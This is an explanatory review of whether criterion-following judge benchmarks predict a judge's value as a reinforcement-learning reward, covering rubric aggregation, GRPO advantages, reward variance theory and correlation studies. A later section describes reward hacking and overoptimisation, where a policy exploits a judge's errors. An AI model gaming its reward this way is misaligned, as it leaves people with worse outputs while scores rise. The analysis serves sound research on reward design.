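# Whether criterion-following benchmark scores predict a judge's value as a training reward

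## What the benchmarks score and what a training reward must do

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number for how good the response is. Developers use that number to train language models with reinforcement learning, in which the language model answers prompts, each answer receives a score, and an update makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A short script can often score arithmetic or computer code, but no script can grade an explanation of a diagnosis or a letter to a landlord, so developers use another AI model to score tasks like these.

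Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the classic recipe in three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect people's preferences between responses and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they sample responses from the language model, rate them with the reward model, and use the ratings to optimise the language model. The rating is a *proxy reward* because it stands in for the quality people want. More recently, developers have also prompted general language models to grade responses instead of training a reward model. Here, *judge* means either kind of grader, and *policy* means the language model that developers are training or sampling from.

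A traditional reward model receives no stated standard and has to infer one from the responses people chose. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out a problem with this in *RewardAnything*. A customer-service chatbot should be brief and a research assistant detailed, so the ranking of the same two responses to the same prompt should sometimes reverse. They instead give the judge a standard in plain language along with the response. Several benchmarks now test how correctly judges apply such standards. A separate question is whether a high score predicts a better policy when the same judge supplies the training reward.

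### From criteria to one number

A *criterion* is one plain-language requirement. A *principle* is a criterion meant for many prompts. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) defines a principle as an axis on which a response can get a yes or a no, such as clarity or the absence of repetition. A *rubric* is a list of criteria written for one prompt.

Reinforcement learning needs a single number per response, so somebody has to turn a column of yeses and noes into one. The usual rule, which Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, call explicit aggregation, is the weighted share of criteria met:

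score = (w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₘzₘ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₘ)

Here m is the number of criteria, wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and zⱼ is 1 if the judge marks that criterion as met and 0 if not. Dividing by the total weight keeps the score between 0 and 1, so scores are comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics. Some judges instead return a probability that the response meets the criterion, which replaces zⱼ. Gunjal and colleagues set the weights by label: 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for a pitfall. They phrase pitfalls positively ("avoids misinformation"), so meeting one of these criteria adds to the score.

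They also tried an implicit version, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one overall rating from 1 to 10. The developer doesn't have to tune weights, but there are no separate verdicts to check, so a benchmark of criterion-by-criterion accuracy measures only part of what such a judge does as a reward.

### One prompt, three uses

Suppose a user asks for an explanation of blockchain to read to their grandparents. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses this prompt to show that an instruction can imply a requirement without stating it, in this case that the answer should avoid jargon. An invented rubric for the prompt might have three items: the answer correctly explains that many computers keep matching copies of one record (essential, 1.0), avoids technical jargon (important, 0.7), and uses an everyday comparison (optional, 0.3). The weights add up to 2.0.

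Take four answers, all of them accurate, and a lenient judge with a single fault: it passes every answer on jargon.

| Answer | Accurate | No jargon | Comparison | Correct score | Correct advantage | Lenient judge's score | Resulting advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | 1.00 | +1.3 | 1.00 | +1.0 |
| B | yes | yes | no | 0.85 | +0.5 | 0.85 | −1.0 |
| C | yes | no | yes | 0.65 | −0.5 | 1.00 | +1.0 |
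| D | yes | no | no | 0.50 | −1.3 | 0.85 | −1.0 |

A benchmark contains answers with labels that people or stronger models have already agreed on. An item might be a pair of answers, say A and D, with the label "A is better". The lenient judge passes this item because it scores A at 1.00 and D at 0.85, but it fails on the pair B and C. An item might instead be a single verdict, such as whether C avoids jargon, which exposes the judge's fault directly. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, note that criterion verdicts carry more information than a pairwise label, because anyone with the verdicts can work out which answer wins, but the winner alone does not show which criteria each answer met.

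*Best-of-n* is the simplest way to use a judge. The policy writes n answers to a prompt, the judge scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. The policy itself does not change. Of these four answers, the lenient judge ties A and C for the top score, so the grandparents may receive the answer with jargon. The judge's confusion of B with D doesn't affect which answer they receive, since neither has the top score.

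Group Relative Policy Optimization, or *GRPO*, does change the policy. The method comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), and it too begins by sampling a group of answers to one prompt and scoring them all. It then converts each reward into an *advantage*:

advantage of answer i = (reward of answer i − group mean) / group standard deviation

The update raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of answers with a negative one. The objective also limits how much a single update can gain by moving the policy, and it penalises drift from a reference model. With correct scores, the four answers have a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of about 0.19, so the update favours A strongly and B mildly, and lowers the probability of C and D.

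With the lenient judge, the mean is 0.925 and the standard deviation is only 0.075. The advantages of B and C change sign. The update now discourages a plain answer and encourages a jargon-laden one, because the comparison is the only remaining source of difference in the scores. Averaged over the group, the pressure against jargon is exactly zero. The lenient judge's scores span only 0.15, while the correct ones span 0.50, but dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantages nearly the same size, so the mistaken signal is close to full strength.

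If all four rewards had been equal, every advantage would have been zero and the policy would have learned nothing from the prompt. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero in that case, as *OR Else* (2026) explains, but the advantages are still zero.

The same twelve verdicts thus matter in different ways. A benchmark usually counts the errors, perhaps weighting them. Best-of-n is affected only by errors that change which answer wins. GRPO uses how every answer scores relative to its group, and does so again after each update.

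### The metrics and the four benchmarks

A judge's *static score* is its result on a fixed set of stored responses. When the test supplies the criteria, this is a *criterion-following score*. Most of these scores use one of three metrics, and the lenient judge can illustrate all three.

*Pairwise accuracy* is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the response labelled as better. Four answers make six pairs. The lenient judge gets three right, reverses one (B and C) and ties on two, so its accuracy is 50 per cent if ties count as errors.

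*Macro-F1* scores a judge's individual verdicts. The F1 score for "met" combines the share of the judge's "met" verdicts that are correct with the share of the criteria actually met that the judge marks as "met". Macro-F1 is the average of this score and the equivalent score for "not met". The lenient judge is right on ten of twelve verdicts, or 83 per cent, but it misses two of the four violations. Its F1 is 0.89 for "met" and 0.67 for "not met", so its macro-F1 is 0.78. The averaging matters because most criteria are met in most responses, so plain accuracy overrates a judge that nearly always says "met".

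*Kendall's tau* measures agreement between two rankings. It is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in reverse order, divided by the total number of pairs. A value of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relation, and −1 means complete reversal. The tau-b variant adjusts for ties. The lenient judge's tau-b is about 0.41.

Four benchmarks recur in the evidence. Each gives the judge criteria in at least one condition, but their tasks differ.

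Yu and colleagues built RABench by pairing 50 principles with prompts from an older general benchmark. Ten language models wrote responses to each prompt while trying to follow the principle, and the judge must score or rank the responses by how well they follow it. The benchmark contains 1,002 rankings, equivalent to 31,806 pairs. Four language models produced the labels by consensus, and human annotators then checked the labels. The metrics are pairwise accuracy, Kendall's tau and NDCG, a ranking measure that gives most weight to the top places.

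Wang and colleagues' PrincipleBench has 487 response pairs. In each pair, all three human annotators agreed that one response fulfils a stated principle and the other does not, and the judge must pick the one that does. The metric is accuracy, and a judge that compares the two responses side by side is scored as correct only if it picks the right one in both orders.

*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) contains 842 instructions and 6,011 responses from 16 models. Each instruction has a checklist of constraints, a little over five on average. The judge must decide whether each response meets each constraint, and the share it marks as met determines how the responses rank. The paper reports F1 separately for met and unmet constraints, and tau-b for the ranking. It also includes a version without the checklist, which tests general judgement more than criterion following.

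RubricBench, from Zhang and colleagues, has 1,147 response pairs and a human-written rubric of two to ten yes-or-no items for each pair. The judge picks the better response once with no rubric, once with a rubric it writes itself, and once with the human-written one. Only the last condition isolates how well the judge applies given criteria. Even there, the main metric is pairwise accuracy on the final choice, so two wrong verdicts on rubric items don't affect the score if they cancel out.

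A "criterion-following score" can therefore mean the ranking of a list by one broad principle, a choice between two responses, or tens of thousands of separate verdicts. None of these quite matches how a rubric reward is calculated. Xie and colleagues list four things an evaluation set needs to reproduce that calculation: explicit criteria, several responses to the same prompt, a label for every response and criterion, and weights. By their count, IF-RewardBench lacks only the weights, while RubricBench has only the first two. They built two sets to fill the gap, with labels from the language model GPT-4o.

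Without weights on the constraints, Wen and colleagues record a preference between two responses only when one meets every constraint the other meets and at least one more. This rule is sensible for a benchmark because it avoids arguments about which constraint matters most. But it excludes the pair B and C in the example, since only B has the plain language and only C has the comparison. That pair is the only one the lenient judge reverses outright, so the benchmark would miss the error. A GRPO update cannot exclude the pair. If the policy produces both answers, the reward has to rank one above the other or score them equally, and the policy will learn from those scores.

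### Stored responses and fresh ones

Models other than the policy wrote all the responses in these four benchmarks before the judge was tested. In training, the responses are *on-policy*, meaning that the current policy generates them. Gunjal and colleagues, for instance, sample 16 responses per prompt from the current policy and use the judge's scores to update it, so the next batch comes from a slightly different model.

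The difference also depends on the judge, because each update makes whatever the judge scored highly more common, including what it scored highly by mistake. After a few hundred updates, a fault that affects one stored response in fifty can affect a much larger share of what the policy writes.

Researchers can partly measure, without any training, how much a static score depends on the responses being judged. Xie and colleagues tested a small judge, a simple classifier that reads the internal activations of a 1.7-billion-parameter language model, on science answers from a dataset's references and from one other model. Its macro-F1 was 0.835, and it fell to 0.741 when they added answers from two more model families without changing the judge. Some of the drop may have occurred because the added answers were harder to judge, not because they came from unfamiliar models, but in either case the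 score depends on both the judge and the response set.

Wen and colleagues also found that judges have more difficulty ranking responses from stronger models, probably because those responses are better and differ less from one another. As a policy improves during training, its responses should therefore become harder to rank. *DeepSeekMath*, which introduced GRPO, also warned that as training goes on, the old reward model may no longer be good enough to supervise the current policy. It therefore kept retraining the reward model on new samples from the policy, mixed with 10 per cent older data.

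The way benchmark builders select cases widens the gap further. They need labels that people can defend, so they discard disputed cases. Wang and colleagues kept a principle only where all three annotators agreed, and Wen and colleagues kept the 71.2 per cent of preference relations that both of their annotators confirmed. Zhang and colleagues also filtered for difficulty, selecting pairs in which, for example, the worse response is at least one and a half times as long as the better one, is better formatted, or sounds more confident. These choices are reasonable for a test, but a judge used as a reward must also grade the disputed cases, in whatever proportion the policy produces them.

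### What "predict" can mean

The question is whether a judge's static score predicts its *training value*, meaning how good the policy becomes when the judge supplies the reward. Something other than that judge has to measure the policy, because a policy trained with a lenient judge will score well with that judge whether or not its answers are good. The usual choice is a *reference evaluator*, which may be a stronger model, a panel of models or human raters. For best-of-n, the corresponding outcome is the quality of the answers the judge selects, and a static score might predict that well but predict the result of GRPO badly. Wen and colleagues check their benchmark against best-of-n only, while Yu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues each train a policy with their own judge.

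Saying that benchmark scores "predict" a judge's value as a training reward can mean at least three things. The most common is about ranking: if judge X scores above judge Y on the benchmark, the policy trained with X ends up better than the policy trained with Y. Testing this requires training the same starting policy with each of several judges under the same settings, so that only the judge differs.

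A weaker but still useful claim is that the benchmark screens out bad judges. Training may reliably go wrong when the judge scores below some threshold, while differences in score above it predict little about how well training goes. To find such a threshold, an experimenter has to include some poor judges on purpose, which few developers would otherwise have reason to do.

The strongest claim is that a benchmark score predicts the size of the gain, so that five more points lead to a predictable improvement in the policy. This requires the relation between score and improvement to be stable across policies, tasks and lengths of training. The worked example gives some reason for doubt, since two judges that each got ten of twelve verdicts right could produce quite different advantages depending on which two they got wrong.

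Evidence for one of these claims may not support another. Suppose a study takes fifteen judges, ranging from barely better than chance to excellent, and finds a strong correlation between their static scores and the quality of the policies trained with them. The weak judges could account for nearly all of that correlation, in which case the study would be of little use to a developer choosing between two judges that score 88 and 91.

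## Theory: why an accurate judge can be a poor reward

Pairwise accuracy depends only on the order in which a judge ranks responses. A judge that scores a good response at 0.51 and a bad one at 0.50 is as accurate on that pair as a judge that scores them at 0.9 and 0.1. Reinforcement learning uses the scores themselves, so the size of the gap can matter. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this effect for *policy gradient* methods such as GRPO, which repeatedly adjust the policy's parameters in the direction that most increases its average reward. The paper proves that a judge can rank every pair of responses correctly and still train a policy extremely slowly if its rewards for the responses the policy writes are nearly equal.

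### Reward variance and the speed of learning

The important quantity is *reward variance*, the variance of the judge's scores over the policy's responses to a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two responses drawn at random from the policy, so it measures how far apart the judge scores the responses the policy is likely to produce. An accurate judge can have high or low reward variance, because multiplying every score by 0.001 preserves the ranking but divides the variance by a million.

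Low variance puts a floor under training time. Suppose a language model trains on a judge's scores, with or without a penalty for drifting from its starting point. The time until the average reward on a prompt rises by some chosen amount is then at least

time ≥ C / (average reward variance)^(1/3)

The average covers the training prompts and uses the starting policy's responses. C depends on the size of the chosen rise, the drift penalty, the maximum response length, and how much the model's outputs change with its parameters. A thousandfold fall in variance raises the floor tenfold. The floor applies to a rise in either the judge's reward or the *true reward*, meaning the quality people want.

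If all the likely responses earn about the same reward, small changes in their probabilities barely change the average reward, so the gradient is tiny. Razin and colleagues showed that the gradient also can't grow quickly from there. The proof assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps, whereas real training estimates gradients from samples.

The result about accuracy also assumes a "tabular" policy, which has a separate adjustable number for every possible response instead of a shared neural network. For any such starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate judge under which the true reward takes arbitrarily long to rise by the chosen amount. There is also a judge that gets almost every pair wrong but raises the true reward quickly, provided the drift penalty is small. Training with the accurate judge is slow because it gives all the likely responses almost the same score. The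 inaccurate judge gives a high score to one good response and misorders nearly everything else. Training with it takes time at most of order 1/p, where p is the starting probability of the good response, so this bound guarantees fast training only if the policy already writes that response now and then.

The full theorem covers almost any two levels of accuracy, so at nearly every level some judges train a policy fast and others slowly. It therefore doesn't imply that accuracy is a bad sign. It also proves only that such judges exist, and how often real judges resemble the constructed ones has to be measured.

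Razin and colleagues tested this with *RLOO*, a policy gradient method that compares each response with others to the same prompt but, unlike GRPO, doesn't divide by their standard deviation. They used ArmoRM, a strong reward model, as a stand-in for the true reward. They trained five judges on different mixes of responses and made a sixth by multiplying ArmoRM's rewards by 0.001 on half the prompts. The sixth judge ranked the responses to each prompt perfectly, yet the true reward rose much more slowly with it than with less accurate judges. After one epoch of training Pythia-2.8B, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses, and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy.

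Those correlations come from only six judges, one of which the experimenters designed to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation for accuracy is weak evidence about ordinary judges. The correlation for variance is also less stable than it looks, since it ranged from 0.26 to 0.41 across set-ups with a smaller policy, Pythia-1B. High-variance judges had an advantage only early in training. In the first couple of epochs, training on some imperfect judges even worked better than training on ArmoRM directly, but with longer training their gains levelled off sooner and could reverse.

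### Why the best judge differs from policy to policy

Reward variance depends on which policy writes the responses. A judge that penalises jargon will give different scores to the answers of a policy that uses jargon half the time. A policy that never uses jargon will get the same score for every answer, so it will learn nothing from that judge.

Razin and colleagues turned this into a theorem, again for tabular policies. They constructed two judges and two groups of starting policies, all with the same average true reward. Each judge trains a different group quickly and the other arbitrarily slowly. Much as in the jargon example, each judge gives a high score to one particular good response and the same low score to everything else, and each group of policies almost never writes one of the two high-scoring responses. The theorem implies that no single ranking of judges, such as a benchmark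 leaderboard, can be right for every policy.

The same thing happened with four public reward models, whose scores on RewardBench, a general benchmark of pairwise accuracy, ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. For the instruction-tuned model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the top-scoring judge produced the largest gain, 0.124 against 0.105 for the runner-up. For a version of Llama-3.2-1B that Razin and colleagues fine-tuned, a judge that scored only 74.5 produced the largest gain, 0.320 against 0.278 for the top scorer. For Pythia-1B, the judges scoring 88.4 and 74.5 produced about equal gains, both larger than the top scorer's.

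The judge with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest reward variance for all three policies. Training with this judge increased its reward the most each time, but never produced the best policy. High variance helps a policy learn faster whatever the judge rewards, including the judge's mistakes.

### Best-of-n needs only the order

None of this applies to best-of-n, where Razin and colleagues proved that a perfectly accurate judge is optimal for any policy and any n. A judge that ranks all responses correctly gives its highest score to the best candidate, and no other judge can pick a better one. It makes no difference whether that candidate leads by 0.5 or by 0.0001. Wen and colleagues' best-of-n check of IF-RewardBench therefore doesn't show how well a judge works in training, where the size of the score gaps also matters.

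### GRPO cancels the scale and keeps the noise

The theorems describe plain policy gradients. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which changes the conclusion about spread. Suppose two judges correctly rank four responses, numbered in order of true quality. One judge spreads its scores widely, and the other puts them all near the top of the scale. Suppose the same small error then affects both judges, raising the score of response 2 by 0.02 and lowering the score of response 3 by 0.02.

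| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide scores | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Advantages | −1.34 | −0.45 | +0.45 | +1.34 |
| Narrow scores | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Advantages | −1.34 | −0.45 | +0.45 | +1.34 |
| Wide scores with error | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Advantages | −1.37 | −0.36 | +0.36 | +1.37 |
| Narrow scores with error | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
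| Advantages | −1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +1.00 |

Without the error, the wide scores have 400 times the variance of the narrow ones. If every prompt looked like this, the lower bound on training time under a plain policy gradient would be about seven times higher for the narrow judge. Under GRPO, the two judges give identical advantages because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference in scale. For the same reason, GRPO should remove most of the disadvantage of the perfectly accurate judge that Razin and colleagues built, which multiplied every reward on a prompt by 0.001.

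The error barely affects the wide judge, but it scrambles the narrow judge's ranking, so response 2 now ties with the best response and response 3 ties with the worst. As with the lenient judge, the update encourages a response it should discourage. So under GRPO, a small spread is harmless by itself, but ties and noise that is large compared with the spread are harmful.

*RAGEN-2* (2026) generalizes this with a lower bound on the expected squared error in GRPO's gradient estimate for one prompt. The bound is proportional to the noise variance divided by the reward variance, and inversely proportional to the number of sampled responses. Halving the reward variance therefore doubles the bound, and sampling twice as many responses returns it to its original value.

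GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation can amplify reward noise enough to make training fail. *Harnessing the Power of Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model-Based Information Retriever* (2025) describes a search system whose reward estimates had a sampling variance of only about 0.00001. When all the responses in a group deserved the same reward, GRPO scaled this variance up to 1, and training failed. The fix was to subtract the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports a milder case, in which dropping the division improved the quality and variety of the policy's responses when the judge was a learned reward model. The change made little difference when rewards were sparse and noise-free.

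Dropping the division has a drawback, however. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) argues that reward variance tracks how sharply the objective curves, so dividing by the standard deviation sets a sensible step size for each prompt. On two sets of mathematics problems, the division helped most in the middle of training and on harder prompts. *MMR1* (2025) derives a bound by which prompts with higher reward variance guarantee larger expected improvements even under GRPO. But in the worked example, multiplying every reward by ten raises the variance a hundredfold and changes no advantage. Higher variance is therefore useful when it comes from real differences between responses, rather than from the scale of the rewards.

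Razin and colleagues' GRPO runs fit this reading. For Pythia-1B, the judge with the lowest reward variance of the four produced the best policy, with a gain of 0.131 against 0.067 to 0.101 for the others, so moderate differences in variance clearly didn't decide the outcome. The same judge also came narrowly first with RLOO, so the result isn't specific to GRPO.

For a judge that only passes or fails each response, *Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives the effect of errors exactly:

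average advantage of good responses − average advantage of bad ones = (1 − false-negative rate − false-positive rate) / standard deviation of the reward

A judge that fails 10 per cent of good responses and passes 30 per cent of bad ones has a numerator of 0.6, so training moves in the right direction, but more slowly than with a perfect judge. For the lenient judge's verdicts on jargon, the false-positive rate is 1 and the numerator is 0. If the two error rates add up to more than 1, training favours bad responses. Any judge that does better than chance therefore moves training in the right direction, provided its errors are random. But the formula uses one error rate for all bad responses, whereas a real judge may mostly pass bad responses written in a particular style, which a policy can learn.

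### Which errors hurt and which help

Accuracy counts every misranked pair as equally bad. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, argue that some errors do no damage and a few speed training up. They analyse a simple setting with one prompt, exact gradients and, in the basic case, responses that have nothing in common. There, the score that determines a response's probability grows at a rate equal to

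current probability × (its reward − the policy's average reward)

In one simulation, the best response has a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 0.05, while a mediocre response has a reward of 0.8 and a starting probability of 0.5. Three bad responses, each with a reward of −1, share the remaining 0.45. The average reward is 0, so the best response grows at a rate of 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 and the mediocre one at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, eight times as fast. The policy concentrates on the mediocre response, and once it produces almost nothing else, the reward variance falls to nearly zero and training stalls.

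If the judge mistakenly gives the mediocre response −1 as well, the average falls to −0.9. The best response then grows at 0.05 × 1.9 = 0.095 while the mediocre one shrinks, so the policy moves directly toward the best response. Shang and colleagues prove that the delay caused by the *correct* reward can become arbitrarily long as the starting probability of the best response falls.

The example also qualifies the earlier result about variance. The starting reward variance is 0.82 with the correct rewards and 0.19 with the mistaken ones, yet training is faster with the mistaken ones. Starting variance also can't predict a later collapse.

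The full classification is as follows.

| The judge's error | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Scores a bad response above the best one | Harmful: the policy may learn the bad response |
| Gives a middling score to a bad response that the policy writes more often than the best one | Harmful: the policy can stall on it |
| Gives a wrong score that is still below the policy's starting average | Usually harmless, unless the response is one of the best |
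| Gives a wrong score to a response the policy almost never writes | Harmless, for a limited time |
| Gives a low score to a mediocre response that the policy writes more often than the best one | Helpful: the policy avoids stalling on it |

The guarantee for rare responses, however, weakens exponentially as training lengthens, so a fault that is harmless in a short run may matter in a long one. Real responses also have things in common. If the mediocre response resembles the best one, learning the mediocre response brings the policy closer to the best one, and withholding credit from the mediocre response could be a mistake.

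Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on prompts with two added constraints, such as starting the response with a verb and beginning each word with the next letter of the alphabet. They compared two reward rules. One gave 0.5 for each constraint met, as a rubric with two equally weighted criteria would. The other gave 1 for meeting both constraints and 0 otherwise. When the policy started out much better at one constraint than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could get it to learn both. When the constraints were about equally hard, both rules tended to work.

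The constraints came from a benchmark with rule-based checks, so the usual weaknesses of an AI judge did not cause this result. A judge could score perfectly on a criterion-following benchmark and still produce a policy that ignores half its instructions, because of how the developer combines the verdicts. The all-or-nothing rule is also unreliable. In the setting where it beat partial credit, it succeeded in roughly half the runs, and in the others the policy learned neither constraint. With some other pairs of unequal difficulty, partial credit taught both constraints without trouble.

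### Thirteen judges and four policies

Shang and colleagues then asked whether their classification could improve on accuracy as a predictor. They trained four small language models with RLOO on about 9,800 prompts, using each of 13 reward models in turn, with three runs per combination. ArmoRM again served as the reference evaluator. They compared the gains with several versions of accuracy, all using ArmoRM's preferences as the correct labels:

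- Plain accuracy is the share of prompts on which the judge scores the preferred response highest.
- *Harm-aware accuracy* forgives a misranking if the worse response still scores below the judge's average for the policy's own responses.
- The weighted versions of both count an example more heavily if the policy is more likely to write its responses.

They calculated these on the training prompts and on RewardBench 2. The table gives Spearman correlations, worked out from the paper's published results, between each measure and the gain in reward. A value of 1 would mean that the measure puts the 13 judges in the same order as the gain in reward does.

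| Policy | RewardBench 2, plain | Training prompts, plain | Plain, weighted | Harm-aware | Harm-aware, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.4 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.9 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

For three of the four policies, judges with higher accuracy on RewardBench 2 tended to train worse policies. Accuracy measured on the training prompts was a better predictor, and forgiving harmless errors usually improved it a little more, but no version predicted well. Choosing the judge with the highest RewardBench 2 accuracy would have missed 6 per cent of the best available gain on Qwen3 and about a quarter on the other three policies. Choosing by unweighted harm-aware accuracy would have found the best judge for both Llama models but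 missed 22 per cent of the gain on OLMo.

How well a judge works as a reward can depend heavily on the policy being trained. InternLM2-1.8B-reward had only the sixth-highest plain accuracy on the training prompts, but it trained the best OLMo policy of all 13 judges. When it was used to train Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the ArmoRM reward fell by 1.9, while every other judge raised it by 0.3 to 0.5. The poor result wasn't specific to ArmoRM, since the trained policy also won less than 1 per cent of comparisons with the original policy when a GPT model was the evaluator.

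A RewardBench 2 threshold that screened out this bad judge would also have screened out a useful one. The benchmark ranked this judge second from the bottom and RM-Gemma-2B last, but training with RM-Gemma-2B produced the second-best policy from both Llama-3.2-3B and OLMo.

These correlations depend heavily on the reference evaluator, so they shouldn't be read as a property of accuracy in general. When Shang and colleagues repeated the Llama-3.2-1B experiment with a Skywork model as the reference, the correlation between plain accuracy on the training prompts and the gain rose from −0.1 to about 0.8. Five of the 13 judges in that version were also Skywork models, and they took the top five places. A judge that resembles the reference evaluator will agree with it on stored pairs and will also train policies that the evaluator scores highly, so part of that 0.8 probably reflects similarity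 between models from the same family.

### When the true reward turns down

A policy can exploit the error at the top of Shang and colleagues' list, a high score for a bad response. Exploiting a judge's errors is called *reward hacking*, and it causes *overoptimisation*, the stage at which the proxy reward (the judge's score) still rises but the reference evaluator's score stalls or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) were the first to measure this carefully, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller judges, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences and then optimised a policy against each one. The gold score rose at first, peaked and then fell, while the judge's own score kept climbing.

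Gao and colleagues found a formula for each method:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here d measures how far optimisation has moved the policy from its starting point (the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions). α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends back down. For best-of-n, quality peaks at d = α/(2β). The formula, fitted on values of n up to 1,000, correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. So best-of-n also overoptimises when the judge is imperfect. The proof that best-of-n needs only an accurate judge covers only a judge that makes no ranking errors.

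In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for judges of every size, and only β differed. Large and small judges therefore improved the policy about equally well at first, and the large ones were better later, when the small ones' scores had become misleading. A short training run can miss differences between judges that would appear in a longer one. This complements Razin and colleagues' result, in which spread governs the early phase and accuracy matters later.

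Gao and colleagues also found some evidence, which they call weak, in favour of static scores. Judges with equal loss on held-out comparisons seemed about equally robust to optimisation, regardless of their size and training data. But the conditions were unusually favourable, because all the judges shared one architecture and the held-out comparisons used responses from the policy and labels from the gold model, which no public benchmark can offer.

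They also asked how much of the curve random noise could explain. If a judge's score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution, the share of any rise in score that is real equals

variance of true reward / (variance of true reward + variance of noise)

With noise of typical size 0.02, that share is about 99 per cent for the wide scores in the GRPO example and 24 per cent for the narrow ones. But noise of this kind can only slow the rise of the true reward, not make it fall as it did in the experiments. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise must be less well behaved than this or there must be another kind of failure, such as a policy finding responses that the judge systematically overrates.

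### What changes when the judge receives criteria

The reward models in these experiments each applied one built-in standard. Extending their results to judges that receive written criteria is an inference that none of these papers tests. Such a judge is in effect a different reward for each criterion. Its scores may vary widely for "avoids jargon" and hardly at all for "is accurate", and its errors may be random on one and favor a particular style on the other. Each criterion then has its own variance, noise and mix of harmful and harmless errors, all of which also depend on the policy. A benchmark that averages over criteria mixes these together.

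Suppose one judge is right 98 per cent of the time about accuracy and 70 per cent of the time about jargon, while a second is right 84 per cent of the time about each. Both average 84 per cent, so they get the same benchmark score. If the policy's answers are nearly always accurate but vary in how much jargon they use, the accuracy item should add the same amount to almost every score, and GRPO removes that amount when it subtracts the group mean. The policy then learns mostly from the jargon item, so the second judge is probably the better reward. The first judge would probably be better for a policy that writes plainly but often gets its facts wrong.

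## Correlation studies of general reward-model benchmarks

Most of the evidence linking static benchmark scores to trained policies comes from judges that receive no criterion. Researchers train a policy with each of several judges, or have each judge pick the best of several answers, and calculate how closely the results correlate with the judges' benchmark scores. The published correlations range from below zero to about 0.9.

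Many of these studies train with Proximal Policy Optimization (*PPO*), an older algorithm related to GRPO. PPO compares each reward with a prediction from a second trained network instead of the group's average. Several also report Pearson correlations, which measure how closely the points follow a straight line, rather than Spearman correlations.

### The studies of 2024

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one behind IF-RewardBench, trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each on preference data with a different share of the labels flipped. Each reward model served in turn as the reference evaluator, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. A proxy's accuracy was how often it agreed with the reference on the response pairs in RewardBench. The outcome was the gain in reference score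 from optimising a policy against the proxy, as a fraction of the gain from optimising against the reference directly.

Accuracy had a Spearman correlation of 0.75 with the outcome for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. In the PPO runs, the policy trained with the most accurate proxy did about as well, on average, as if it had always ranked second out of nine. That is a decent result for a test that takes little compute, but proxies with nearly the same accuracy sometimes produced quite different policies, and Wen, Lou and colleagues call the relationship weak.

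The correlation also depended on which responses they used to measure accuracy. Replacing RewardBench's responses with the policy's own raised the correlation with PPO results only from 0.61 to 0.65, and lowered the correlation with best-of-n results from 0.75 to 0.64. The quality of the responses mattered more. Accuracy predicted PPO results best when measured on pairs of a top-ranked and a middling response, and best-of-n results best when measured on pairs of a middling and a poor response. Wen, Lou and colleagues attribute this difference to PPO's stronger optimisation, which improves the policy's responses until only the distinctions among good responses matter.

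The correlation with PPO results also fell steadily as more of the test prompts were rewritten, while paraphrasing alone had little effect on the correlation with best-of-n results. For mathematics, accuracy on the test prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with best-of-n results but only 0.15 with PPO results. Using five responses per prompt instead of two raised the PPO correlation from 0.64 to between 0.66 and 0.69 for most metrics. When the total number of human comparisons was fixed, however, the extra responses gave no significant advantage for PPO.

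They also worked out what accuracy would imply if a judge's score were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, the same assumption that Gao and colleagues examined. Their equations reduce to

share of a rise in the judge's score that is real = sin²(π × (accuracy − ½))

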